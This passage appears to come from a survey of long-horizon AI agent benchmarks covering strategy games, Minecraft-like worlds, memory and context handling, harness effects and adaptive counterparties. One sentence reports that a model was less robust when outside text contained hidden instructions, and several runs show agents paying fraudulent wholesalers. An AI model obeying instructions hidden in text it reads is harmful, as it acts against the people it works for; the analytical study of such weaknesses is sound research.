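Measuring agents early in a game might take less time than playing full games. Andrews and colleagues tried 13 measures on their main map, and the share of the map explored by turn 100 separated the models most consistently. Final score, number of cities and income varied more between runs of the same model than between models. However, this consistency doesn't show that early exploration predicts success, and three wins are too few to check whether early explorers win more often. A separate benchmark also called *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026)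 instead scores agents in Civilization V by their estimated chance of winning as the game goes on.

The agents probably knew enough about Civilization VI to play better than they did. Models can learn from a decade of guides and forum posts about the game, and the playbook repeated the main advice. The agents knew they should check on their rivals but often did not. The test therefore measures attention and execution through a particular set of tools more than knowledge or strategy quality.

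### A strategist with someone else's army

*CivRealm* (2024), which turned Freeciv into a test environment for agents, argued that turn-based play gives a language model plenty of time to plan. According to a summary by Chen, Cheng and colleagues, its language-model agents did reasonably well in mini-games about development, fighting and diplomacy but still could not survive a full game. Their adequate play in the short tasks did not carry over to the long one, but the two differed in more than length, because the full game also combines all the tasks and keeps adding cities, units and options.

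Chen, Cheng and colleagues responded by handing most of the model's work to the game's own program. In Vox Deorum, the model reads a report on the whole game each turn, including every player's victory progress, so it can't miss a rival's progress by failing to request it. The model chooses which type of victory to pursue, the economic and military priorities, the next technology and policy, and a diplomatic attitude. The game's program then moves the units and runs the cities, so the model can't fail to build a unit by forgetting to order it.

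The researchers ran 2,327 full games on small maps with four players. The built-in program set its own strategy in 919 games, GPT-OSS-120B set it in 983, and GLM-4.6 set it in 425. The estimated win rate was 2.7 percentage points lower with GPT-OSS-120B than with the program alone, and 1.6 points lower with GLM-4.6. Neither difference was statistically significant. For GPT-OSS-120B, the 95% range calculated from the published p-value runs from about 6.5 points worse to 1 point better.

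With GPT-OSS-120B as strategist, players won by conquest 31.5 points more often and by culture less often, but the strategist had little effect on how often they won overall. The models' strategies may have been about as good as the built-in ones, or strategy at this level may matter little when the same program moves everyone's units. Games with randomly chosen strategies could have separated these explanations, but the study included none. The civilisation a player drew affected the win rate much more than the strategist did, and one civilisation raised it by 31.7 points.

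GLM-4.6 changed strategy 13.9 times per 100 turns and GPT-OSS-120B 34.0 times, compared with 51.6 for the built-in program. Chen, Cheng and colleagues call this stubbornness, and describe cases in which a model switched to an aggressive plan to finish a war it was losing. But the program may switch too often, since it did not win significantly more often than the models. The models also had almost no memory to learn from because they saw only the current state, the previous turn's events and their last decision with its rationale.

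Dividing the work this way made the test affordable. A game with GPT-OSS-120B cost about $0.86, so the researchers could play a hundred times as many games as Andrews and colleagues. But the division also means that the test provides little evidence about whether a model can run anything itself.

### Six controllers and a list of goals

Jin and colleagues' SAGA uses a language model in every role but splits the work between a planner and several controllers. The planner starts each turn with a short digest of the situation and looks up details when it needs them. It sends separate instructions to the controllers for cities, civilian units, military units and government, while those for technology and diplomacy follow longer-term goals. This division is meant to let the system change its military plan when an army approaches without cancelling a half-built marketplace. Every six turns, the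 system reviews its progress and sets goals with deadlines.

All the systems in the comparison used the same model, Doubao-Seed-1.8, so the results compare harnesses rather than models. Over ten games of 150 turns each, SAGA scored 60.7 on average, and the best of five alternative planners scored 47.8. Scores varied so much that SAGA's lead over the two best alternatives could be due to chance (p = 0.06 and 0.10). It was significantly ahead of all five only in buildings, with 16.3 against at most 7.5. The alternatives tended to neglect slow investments such as buildings in favour of armies.

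Jin and colleagues also removed parts of SAGA one at a time.

| | Score | Technologies | Buildings | Military |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 60.7 | 13.4 | 16.3 | 59.3 |
| Without descriptions of distances and threats | 45.3 | 12.3 | 10.3 | 38.3 |
| Without tools for looking up details | 30.9 | 9.4 | 3.8 | 30.0 |
| Without regular reviews and goals | 45.1 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 67.5 |

The last row is the most relevant to follow-through. Without regular goals, the planner abandoned research halfway and switched a city to something new before it had finished a building, though the army stayed about as strong. A harness can therefore provide some of the persistence that an agent lacks. But because none of these variants merged the separate plans into one, and the alternative planners used the same six controllers, the experiment does not show how much dividing the planning contributed by itself.

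A change of harness can matter as much as a change of model. SAGA scored 51.2 with the much weaker GPT-4o mini, slightly more than any alternative planner did with Doubao-Seed-1.8. The expert-written instructions for each role also contain strategic advice, so the score partly reflects the designers' knowledge of the game.

### StarCraft II doesn't wait

Slow answers are a disadvantage in StarCraft II because, unlike in a turn-based game, the enemy keeps building while the model generates its response. The model also needs an interface that turns the game into text. TextStarCraft II, the interface from a 2024 paper also led by Weiyu Ma, translated a model's high-level choices into sequences of orders for the game. Ma and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo used it to win 12 of 20 games against level 5 of the built-in opponent, which plays without unfair advantages up to level 7.

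Some of the skill in those games came from the interface, whose designers had written routines into the attack and defend commands. A model that chose "attack" got credit for whatever the routine did next. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) reuses the interface but removes the overly specific routines. Chen, Cheng and colleagues cite a later interface, LLM-PySC2, which gives models less help. Models using it proposed plausible strategies but often issued invalid orders or sent units after the wrong targets.

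Another war game isolates the effect of speed. In *Beyond Scaling*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models command ancient Chinese armies on a hexagonal grid, either taking turns with unlimited time or acting in real time. Kimi K2 Thinking ranked first of 14 models in the turn-based version and 17th of 18 in real time. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-30B, which answers without long reasoning, ranked 11th in the turn-based version and second in real time. It took 492 actions per real-time game, compared with 95 for the reasoning version.

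Nine models appear in both rankings, and the rank correlation, calculated from the published ratings, is −0.07. This is a rough estimate because the sample is so small, and a model's speed depends partly on the servers it runs on. Still, adding a clock was enough to stop one ranking from predicting the other. Most long business tasks allow time to think, so a real-time game could favour the wrong model for them even if it required exactly the same strategic skills.

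Ma and colleagues divide the work between two models to get around the delay. JEV, a fast model that picks one option from a list, has a median response time of 0.42 seconds. GPT-6 Astra reviews the situation about once per minute of game time and sets goals, spending priorities and conditions for attacking. The pair won all four of their games at levels 5 to 7, including two at level 7. They lost their one game at level 8, where the opponent can see more of the map than the normal rules allow.

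In its one game alone, at level 2, JEV reached the 20-minute limit without winning or building a second base. A new base requires saving, but the list of options showed only what JEV could already afford, so it kept buying cheaper things. With GPT-6 Astra's plan in place, the harness can hide lower-priority purchases until there is enough money for the base, so the commitment doesn't depend on the fast model's memory. The plan also sets separate thresholds for starting and ending an attack, so the army doesn't keep switching between attacking and retreating.

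The comparison can't show how much the planner contributed, because Ma and colleagues improved other parts of the system at the same time and played only a handful of games. A second experiment in the paper suggests that short tests can underestimate how well a system plays full games. The combined system fought 105 short battles on 35 maps and won only seven. The models had to direct every unit in these battles, whereas ordinary code handles the details of movement in full games, so a system that is poor at small fights can still beat the strongest fair opponent.

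### Programs that play without a model

*Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) eliminates the delay. A coding agent receives a description of a game, access to it and an empty file, and works on a program until it decides the program is good enough. The finished program then plays unfamiliar maps or starting positions without calling any model. It also avoids the lapses that Andrews and colleagues counted, because code can check on a rival automatically every turn.

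The games include a small dungeon game (a roguelike) in which a trial takes seconds, and StarCraft II and Freeciv, in which a full trial can take minutes to hours. The table shows the share of test games the programs won, averaged over several development sessions per model.

| Model that wrote the program | Roguelike | StarCraft II, strongest fair level (Elite) | StarCraft II, strongest cheating level | Freeciv, one normal opponent |
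|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0% | 0% | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 84.8% | 59% | 0% | 4.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9% | 92% | 69% | 100% |

The three models rank in the same order wherever they can be compared, but the gaps between them vary widely. Claude Fable 5 was 13 points behind GPT-6 Astra on the roguelike and 95 points behind in Freeciv. Small differences in reliability would produce this pattern if they compound over a long game. However, three models can easily rank in the same order by chance, and all the tasks reward the same skill of writing and testing programs.

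Agents sometimes solved a specific problem but still produced a weak program. In one Freeciv session, five newly built settlers died, and the agent twice blamed enemy attacks and added escorts. It then learned from a log entry that the city was disbanding the settlers for lack of food. The agent corrected its rule and confirmed that a new settler survived, but the finished program won only two of 16 games. Results also varied widely between sessions. One GPT-5.6 Sol session lasted about 190 hours and ended with a program that won no games, while two others with the same model and task produced programs that won 12 of 16 and 16 of 16.

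### From Minecraft to a shared survival world

In Minecraft, players mine blocks, craft and build with them, and choose their own goals. Voyager, an agent from 2023, wrote short programs for tasks such as mining and kept the working ones for reuse. It controlled its character through a programming interface instead of a keyboard and mouse.

Recalled knowledge is a serious problem for tests of this kind. Minecraft's recipes are all over the internet, so a model may remember which pickaxe can mine diamonds without working out a plan. *MineExplorer* (2026) criticises existing Minecraft benchmarks for still centring on knowledge specific to the game.

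Newer tests add other agents. *Multi-agent Framework for Time-Sensitive Complementary Collaboration in Minecraft* (2026) introduces TickingCollabBench, in which agents must combine different contributions under time pressure. *AgentWorld* (2026) has 3 to 20 agents in different roles work together for 25 to 55 rounds in an online role-playing world instead of Minecraft. Its high-level tools handle the details of movement, so that scores reflect collaboration rather than skill at controlling movement. If every agent acts in every round, one task takes between 75 and 1,100 agent turns.

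ASIWorld comes closest to a long run. Lin and colleagues started 14 agents at the same moment in the same new world and ran them for seven hours. The agents had to eat, rest, gather materials, make equipment, build houses and explore dungeons. All used the Claude Code harness and could write programs that kept running between model calls. The table shows scores for seven of the 14 agents in two of the four areas of play.

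| | Overall score | Combat | Building | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.7 | 31.4 | 0.0 | 8,039 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.6 | 3.9 | 100.0 | 14,607 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46.0 | 23.7 | 72.7 | 18,439 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 44.9 | 2.8 | 100.0 | 1,935 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38.9 | 8.5 | 72.7 | 2,637 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.6 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 11,415 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.5 | 0.0 | 28.8 | 4,298 |

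Each model played only once, so the order near the top is uncertain. It also depends on how the researchers weighted the areas, since Claude Opus 5.5 fought but built nothing, while Claude Opus 5 mostly built. Across all 14 agents, the number of actions correlated only weakly with overall score (rank correlation 0.38), which could be chance. Gemini 4 Argon came fourth with the fewest actions because it had programs do the repetitive work.

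Lin and colleagues report that early onboarding did not predict final progress. Twelve of the 14 agents completed at least nine of the ten introductory courses, but some of them never finished a house or defeated a boss. The courses could hardly have ranked the agents, however, because nearly all of them scored at or near the maximum. A harder introduction might have predicted more. Timing is also a problem for short tests, because the stronger agents spent the early period reading guides and debugging their programs, then advanced in bursts.

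Agents can rely less on recalled knowledge in a new game with its own rules than in Minecraft, though general experience of survival games still helps. ASIWorld also tests programming, because agents that wrote reliable scripts got much further. It revealed little about how agents deal with one another, because they completed only one trade, of two units of cloth for one of wood, and formed only two parties, neither of which entered a dungeon together.

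Agents were generally good at recovering when the game reported a problem. Every agent that ran out of food eventually found some. One agent tried to build on invalid sites 468 times before it succeeded. Agents did worse when nothing prompted them. Five agents completed a house of 37 pieces, which took hundreds of actions. The guide page that explained the house also explained how to fit a door lock, which required two units of wood and one of stone. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder fitted one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra moved on without fitting one after the counter reached 37 out of 37. A short test that asked for a lock right after the agent had read the page would probably miss this failure, because the instruction would still be fresh.

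## Memory and context management as part of the score

An agent may no longer see an instruction it read hundreds of actions ago. A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness must send it the standing instructions, descriptions of its tools and some of the history each time. The context window limits the length of this text, and many harnesses set a smaller limit. Willison gives Claude Opus 4.8's window as 1,000,000 tokens, while *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of that benchmark, gives the benchmark's limit as 69,000.

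If the harness keeps everything, the number of turns before it runs out of room is

turns until full = (limit − fixed text) / tokens added per turn

Suppose an agent has a context limit of 60,000 tokens, its instructions and tools take up 10,000, and each turn adds 500. Its history would fill the remaining space after 100 turns. A 50-turn card game would use only half of that space, but a business year of 4,000 turns would produce 40 times as much history as fits. Some short games also make memory almost unnecessary. Cattle Trade, for example, shows the agent the current position every turn, so poor notes do the agent little harm.

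### Four ways to lose a warning

Suppose a wholesaler takes full payment on day 12 of a vending run but delivers only half the goods. On day 90, the agent is looking for a cheap supplier. Whether it remembers the wholesaler depends on how the harness handles old messages.

| Method | What the model sees on day 90 | How the warning can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | The most recent messages | The harness has deleted everything from day 12 |
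| Compaction | A summary of older messages, then the recent ones | The summary keeps the wholesaler's prices and omits the missing goods |
| Retrieval | Recent messages and the results of any search | The agent doesn't search, or searches for prices and finds only the price list |
| The agent's own notes | Recent messages and the notes | The agent never wrote the warning down, or doesn't act on it |

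Harnesses often combine these methods. The start-up simulation by He and colleagues deletes all but the last 20 turns and adds the agent's notes to every prompt. They call the notes the only way to keep information for longer than 20 turns, but the agent can also run a command that lists its successes and failures with each client. Truncation therefore removes the agent's conclusions more than the underlying facts, and an agent that remembers to run the command can work out again which clients are bad.

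Compaction usually keeps the main story and drops details that seemed unimportant at the time. The losses accumulate because each new summary partly summarises the previous one. If a detail has probability q of surviving each compaction, and the chances are independent, it survives c compactions with probability q^c. For q = 0.95, this is 60% after ten compactions and 36% after twenty. Deliberately repeating important details in each summary improves their chances, but only if it is clear early on which details will matter.

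Summarising can also cost more than it saves. Providers charge less for recently processed text that a model can reuse from a cache, and replacing that text with a new summary loses the discount. Bouchard reports that on an AI tutor in production use, keeping the full history beat every summarisation strategy he tested on cost, speed and recall. An agent can keep the full history only while it fits in the model's context window.

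With retrieval, the information is kept, but the agent has to look it up. In the first vending machine test, Backlund and Petersson gave agents a notepad, a store of labelled entries and a database that finds texts by similarity of meaning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary of each day, including whether it had been good or bad, but never retrieved any of these summaries, though writing them may still have helped its reasoning.

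If the harness puts the agent's notes into every prompt, the agent can't forget to look them up, but the notes can go out of date. In one of He and colleagues' runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped updating its notes early on, and the notes still listed the company's funds as $152,000 when the real balance had fallen to −$3,000.

### Does a full memory cause breakdowns?

Backlund and Petersson tested this by comparing, for each of their nine models, the average day the 30,000-token memory filled up with the average day sales stopped for good.

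| | Memory full | Sales stop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | day 51 | day 102 |
| o3-mini | day 52 | day 86 |
| GPT-4o | day 50 | day 65 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | day 9 | day 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | day 32 | day 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | day 111 | day 25 |

The Pearson correlation between the two dates was 0.167 across all nine models. The paper concludes that a growing input alone can't explain the decline, since several models continued for weeks after their input stopped growing.

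That conclusion is sound, but the correlation adds little to it. With nine models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.56 to 0.75. The correlation also depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, and rises to 0.81 without it. That model's average and worst results are identical, which suggests they come from a single run. Even the higher correlation would not show that full memories cause breakdowns, because an agent that does little each day fills its memory later and gets through more days before its 2,000 messages run out.

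The dates also can't rule out harm from forgetting. Once the memory is full, the harness deletes something with every new message, and a deleted fact may not matter until weeks later. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after their memory had filled, which is consistent with harm from forgetting but also with breakdowns that simply take time. Forgetting can't explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku typically failed on day 8.

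In a second experiment, GPT-4o mini ran the business with 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of history in memory, and it did worse with more. Backlund and Petersson think this is because models use long inputs poorly. The agents with the smallest memory didn't use their note-taking tools noticeably more often, so better notes don't seem to explain their better results.

Newer models don't always benefit from more history either. He and colleagues let four models see the last 20, 30, 40 or 50 turns of the start-up simulation. Three earned the most with 30 turns, including GPT-5.4 Mini, which earned 123% more than with 20. All three did much worse with longer histories. The fourth, GPT-5.4, did best with 20 turns. With 30, it never learned to accept, staff and start a job in one go, and it completed less than half as much work. Three runs per setting are few for results this variable, but they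 suggest that a test's designers can help one model and hurt another by changing how many past turns the models see.

### Claude Opus 4.8 thinks more and earns less

In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, on the second vending machine test. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 did much better when the company reran it with the effort setting lowered from "Max" to "High", which makes it reason less before acting. It still did not do as well as Opus 4.7.

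Andon Labs hypothesizes that the extra reasoning fills the context window, so the harness compacts the history more often and the agent forgets sooner. The usage figures are consistent with this. Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens at Max as at High, and the harness compacted its history more than twice as often. In the earlier example with q = 0.95, going from ten compactions to twenty lowers a detail's chance of survival from 60% to 36%.

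However, changing the effort setting changes the reasoning as well as the number of compactions. Reasoning five times as much might lead a model to bad decisions even with a perfect memory. To separate these effects, Andon Labs could keep the setting at Max and raise the harness's context limit, since the model can take far more text than the benchmark allows. If compaction is the problem, the longer history should restore most of the lost earnings.

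Compaction is also unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two models. Opus 4.7 at Max used about as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.8 at High and still earned more. Opus 4.8 was also easier to fool than Opus 4.7, which doesn't require forgetting anything. Andon Labs found that it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run, and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. Anthropic, which makes both models, separately found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust in several agent settings, such as when text from outside contains hidden instructions.

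The agent's notes do suggest that it was losing track of its work. It rewrote one strategy document about 100 times per run and built up a dozen overlapping notes, including "biz_state" and "BUSINESS_STATE". It may have created the duplicates because it had forgotten the originals.

The two vending machine studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Backlund and Petersson asked whether older models break down when a sliding window fills, while the later study measured how much a newer model earns when the harness summarises its history more often. Neither study isolates the effect of lost information, which would require deleting or restoring particular facts while leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged.

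### Notebooks at the football club

Wang and colleagues avoid automatic forgetting by making the agent manage its own memory. Each stop in their football simulation starts a new conversation, so the agent's plans and reasons carry over only if it writes them in its notebook.

They give three reasons for this design. First, twenty years of history won't fit in any context window, so some of it must be dropped. Second, if the harness determined what to drop, scores would partly measure the harness. Third, an agent's ability to decide what it will need to know later is a skill worth measuring.

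To see how agents used the notebook, the researchers compared its text at the end of each season with its text a year earlier. Their measure, TF-IDF cosine similarity, counts the words two texts share and gives more weight to rare ones. It is 1 if the wording hasn't changed and 0 if the texts have no words in common.

| | Similarity from season to season | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.91 | 86.4 |
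| Claude Fable 5 | 0.39 | 90.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.31 | 36.9 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.23 | 80.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.20 | 75.8 |

Wang and colleagues see two opposite failures in how the models kept notes. GPT-5.6 Sol kept adding to its notebook until old entries buried the current situation. Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.7-Max rewrote their notebooks so thoroughly each season that no plan lasted long enough to carry out. The winner, Claude Fable 5, kept a stable outline and updated the details.

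The scores support this only weakly. GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth of 15 despite its archive, and Claude Haiku 4.5 came last with a similarity equal to the median. A measure of shared words also can't distinguish a new plan from a reworded old one. Removing the notebook would be a more informative experiment, which Wang and colleagues leave to future work.

An agent can take good notes and still make bad decisions. In a version of the simulation where the models run rival clubs, Claude Opus 4.8 noted in year 10 that it should spend its idle cash on better players. In year 19 it noted that the scoring discounts its reserves, but it still finished with about 2.1 billion credits unspent. A language model checked all the notebooks from the first seven years of that league and found no invented finances or players. A better memory system might not have helped this agent, because its problem was failing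 to act on its notes.

### Who writes notes, and who profits

He and colleagues found that use of the notepad best predicted success in the start-up simulation. They list how often each model wrote notes but give no coefficient for this finding.

| | Rank by final funds (of 12) | Notes per 100 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 5.6 |
| GLM-5 | 2 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 | 0.2 |
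| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 12 | 0.4 |

Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between note-writing and final funds is 0.66, which is unlikely to be chance. Much of this correlation comes from the gap between the top three models and the rest. Among the other nine, it is 0.33, which could easily be chance with so few models.

The content of the agents' notes probably mattered more than how often they wrote them. Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote its notes about 34 times per run. In the first ten turns or so it worked out how the simulation behaved, by turn 20 it had rules for handling jobs, and by turn 25 it had a list of bad clients. In two-thirds of all runs, the agent never recorded a client to avoid. Stronger models may also write better notes, so the correlation doesn't show that the notes increased earnings. Researchers could test this by giving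 Claude Opus 4.6's notes to a weaker model, or by taking the notepad away from a strong one.

### The same model in another harness

Several studies have kept the model the same and changed the software around it. For their start-up simulation, Chen and colleagues wrote a minimal harness because two open-source ones, OpenCode and Pi, had not managed context reliably enough for 500-day runs. Their harness clears the history every simulated week and keeps only the instructions and a memory file that the agent can edit. Their agents acted less often and did worse in two commercial harnesses, which were the coding tools of the models' own makers (Claude Code for Claude Fable 5 and Codex for GPT-5.6 Sol).

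Chen and colleagues suspect that the commercial harnesses hurt performance because their system prompts were written for software engineering, but they couldn't see everything these harnesses do. The harnesses also handle memory differently, so the comparison can't isolate which difference lowered the results. Chance may have contributed too, since GPT-5.6 Sol's results varied widely even within the minimal harness.

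Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticSTS*, built a harness that lets them switch parts of an agent's memory on and off. The agent plays Slay the Spire 2, a game in which the player builds a deck of cards while fighting a series of battles. A typical run takes about 80 minutes and 67 model calls for strategic decisions, while ordinary code and a faster model handle about 500 smaller decisions. For each strategic decision, the harness writes a new prompt of about 5,000 tokens instead of adding to a growing transcript. Depending on the condition, the prompt can include strategy guides for particular situations and summaries of earlier games. Gemini 3.1 Pro played ten games in each condition at the lowest difficulty.

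| Condition | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Stripped-down prompt | 3 of 10 | 70.4 |
| Full prompt, no guides or summaries | 4 of 10 | 69.6 |
| With hand-written strategy guides | 6 of 10 | 85.5 |
| With guides filled in from templates | 6 of 10 | 83.3 |
| With hand-written guides and summaries of earlier games | 6 of 10 | 82.1 |

The difference between three wins and six could easily be luck (p ≈ 0.37), as Cheng and colleagues say. They would need about 42 games per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between win rates of 30% and 60%. The guides and summaries also bring in advice from outside the current game. The experiment therefore mostly tests the value of prior experience and provides little evidence about how to remember a long run while it is happening.

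The researchers also gave the guides and summaries developed with Gemini to two other models, which played five games each. Qwen 3.6 27B's average score rose from 14.6 to 26.9, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 41.3 to 33.8. Neither model won a game, and the uncertainty ranges are wide enough that both changes could be due to chance. If both are real, the same memory helps one model and harms another.

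The largest difference was between complete systems. Two publicly available agents for the same game resend a growing transcript with each decision. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, each lost all five of its games, and one sent as many as 500,000 tokens in a single call. The difference between winning none of ten games and winning six of ten is unlikely to be chance. But the systems also differed in how much the model reasoned and how many actions it chose per call, and one of the losing agents kept sending invalid actions. The harness as a whole clearly affected the results, but its memory may explain only a small part of the difference.

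Pokémon brought the same problem to a wider public in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three gym badges in Pokémon Red, and a few months later Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the nearly identical Pokémon Blue. Gemini's harness, built by the independent developer Joel Zhang, gave the model text from the game's memory, a map of explored areas, and helper agents for pathfinding and boulder puzzles. Claude had less help of this kind, so the results don't show which model was the better player. According to Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5, the first complete run took 813 hours, while Zhang was still changing the harness. A second run with the finished harness took about half as long. With one run each, luck could explain part of the improvement.

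The effect also appears in shorter tests. Vellum, a company that makes tools for AI developers, cites Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line jobs. GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in OpenAI's harness and 78.2% in a public one. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.6% in the public harness, so more than half of GPT-5.5's apparent 8.8-point lead came from the difference in harness.

### Running every model in every harness

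To separate these causes, researchers can run every model in every harness several times. Each result is then a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + chance

The interaction is how much a particular pairing of model and harness adds or loses beyond the separate effects of each. In the invented example below, two models each run a business three times in each of two harnesses. The table shows their profits in thousands of dollars.

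| | Compaction harness | Notebook harness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10, 12, 14 | 4, 6, 8 | 9 |
| Model B | 4, 6, 8 | 6, 8, 10 | 7 |
| Average | 9 | 7 | 8 |

Model A's average is 1 above the overall average of 8, and so is the compaction harness's. Adding both effects to 8 gives an expected score of 10 for Model A with compaction, but that pairing averages 12, so the interaction adds 2. Every pairing averages 2 above or below its expected score. Within each pairing, the runs vary by 2 around their average.

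The variation from each source is the sum of its squared effects over the 12 runs. This is 12 × 1² = 12 for the models, the same for the harnesses, and 12 × 2² = 48 for the interaction. Chance contributes 8 in each of the four pairings, or 32 in total.

Averages of three runs also contain some luck, which inflates the first three figures. The leftover variation of 32 has eight degrees of freedom (12 runs minus four averages), or 4 per degree of freedom. Chance alone would add about 4 to each of the other sources, so the corrected figures subtract that amount from each source and add it to chance.

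| Source | Sum of squares | Share | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 12 | 12% | 8% |
| Harness | 12 | 12% | 8% |
| Interaction | 48 | 46% | 42% |
| Chance | 32 | 31% | 42% |

In this example, which model is better depends on the harness. Model A leads by 6 with compaction and trails by 2 with a notebook. If each developer had tested its model only in the harness that suited it, Model A would have led 12 to 8, and readers might have attributed the whole difference to the models. With only one run per pairing, they could not have separated the interaction between model and harness from chance.

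With these shares, even a short game that measured the model effect perfectly would account for only 8% of the variation between these long runs, a correlation of about 0.28 with single results. Averaging over more runs would reduce the variation due to chance but not the variation due to the interaction. The real shares could be very different, and they depend on which models and harnesses the researchers choose. Choosing very unequal models, for example, would increase the model's share.

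The online-shop study by Shi and colleagues already has this form, but its two harnesses differ in more than memory. An experiment on memory alone would keep the tools, instructions and starting conditions the same and vary only what the harness carries forward. Chen and colleagues report that their best runs cost about $265 with Claude Fable 5 and $153 with GPT-5.6 Sol. At those prices, 12 runs, three per pairing, would cost roughly $2,500, but results in that simulation vary so much that three per pairing would probably be too few.

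### Memory as part of the job

Wang and colleagues would object to excluding memory from the score as a nuisance. A human manager also has to decide what to write down and when to consult those notes. The person who played the first vending machine test noted suppliers' addresses and account numbers without being told to. If a harness did this work for the agent, the test would leave out part of what makes long tasks hard. Giving every model the same empty notebook is a fair way to include that difficulty.

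The argument is strong for a general comparison of models, but giving every model the same notebook can still favor some of them. A model whose developer trained it to work with automatic summaries may do badly with a notebook but well in the product customers use. A company that has already chosen a harness should test models in that harness, while one that plans to build its own needs to know how each model does across several.

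A short game could test some of this skill if it gave agents a small enough memory. In a 60-turn game that shows only the last five turns, an agent would have to record early which opponent bluffs and read that note 40 turns later. The game would identify agents that never take notes or never use them. It would not test whether a notebook is still useful after 300 entries, when the football managers' archives and rewritten plans became a problem.

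## Opponents and trading partners that adapt

An adaptive counterparty is an opponent, supplier or customer that changes its behaviour in response to what the agent does. In a single deal, it knows little about the agent. If the two deal every week for two years, it can learn the agent's habits, test its limits and repeat whatever worked. The agent can keep notes on how a rival bluffs, but they are useful only while the rival keeps bluffing in the same way.

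### A supplier that holds out for one more dollar

Exploitability measures how much a counterparty could gain from this knowledge. The best response to an agent is the behaviour that earns the most against it, given full knowledge of how it acts. Then

exploitability = profit from the best response − profit from ordinary play

Research on poker programs usually compares the best response with perfect play by both sides, but nobody can calculate perfect play for a business negotiation.

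Suppose an agent buys a crate of drinks every week from a supplier whose cost is $18. The agent opens at $20, adds a dollar after each refusal and never offers more than $30. An ordinary supplier accepts any offer of $22 or more, so it sells for $22 and earns $4. A supplier that knew this bidding rule would hold out for $30 and earn $12. The rule's exploitability is the difference, $8 per deal.

In the first deal the supplier doesn't know the rule and could lose the sale by refusing a fair offer. Over many deals it can experiment. Suppose it accepts $22 the first time and holds out for one more dollar in each later deal. It gets $30 in the ninth deal, loses the sale in the tenth by asking for $31, and then takes $30 every week.

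| Deals | Extra profit for the learning supplier | Most it could have gained | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $8 | 0% |
| 10 | $32 | $80 | 40% |
| 100 | $752 | $800 | 94% |

A second agent offers $23 once and walks away if the supplier refuses. It pays a dollar more than the first agent in a single deal, so a one-deal test ranks it lower, even if the tester repeats the test with many new suppliers. Against the learning supplier, its total spending is lower from the fourth deal on. After 100 deals, the first agent has spent $2,934 and the second has spent at most $2,300.

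In Wang and colleagues' football simulation, a mid-ranking model conceded step by step to a player who pushed for higher wages. It raised its offer from 12 million credits a year to 14, then 17, then 18, because it could not estimate what the player was worth.

The simulation also penalizes buyers for probing a seller's limit. It raises the secret minimum price after a refused bid, charges a buyer more for repeated dealings with the same club, and imposes a waiting period on buyers that negotiate too often. The median model made 30 bids for every completed signing, and Gemini 3.5 Flash made 73. A script that could read the secret prices needed only one. Claude Fable 5 did best of the models with nine, but it made only about ten bids per run, so its figure rests on very few signings. Unlike the supplier in the pricing example, these sellers react to the agent by fixed rules and don't work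 out which tactics succeed against a particular manager.

### Buyers that take the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which one language-model agent shops for each customer and another answers for each business. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, which are Mexican restaurants in one set of tests and building contractors in another. A shopping agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives priced proposals and pays for one. It knows what the order usually costs, but has to find out which businesses can meet all the customer's requirements.

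The result of a purchase is

utility = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and the value is twice the usual price. A dinner that usually costs $20 is worth $40, so buying it for $18 gives a utility of $22. If the customer also wanted outdoor seating and the restaurant has none, the utility is −$18.

When the search returned only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total utility. Increasing the number of results from three to 100 cut total utility by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses on the longer lists.

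Every model also strongly favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose it in some conditions. The bias was weakest for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a 4.5-fold advantage for answering first. The researchers' overall estimate of that advantage is higher, at 10- to 30-fold.

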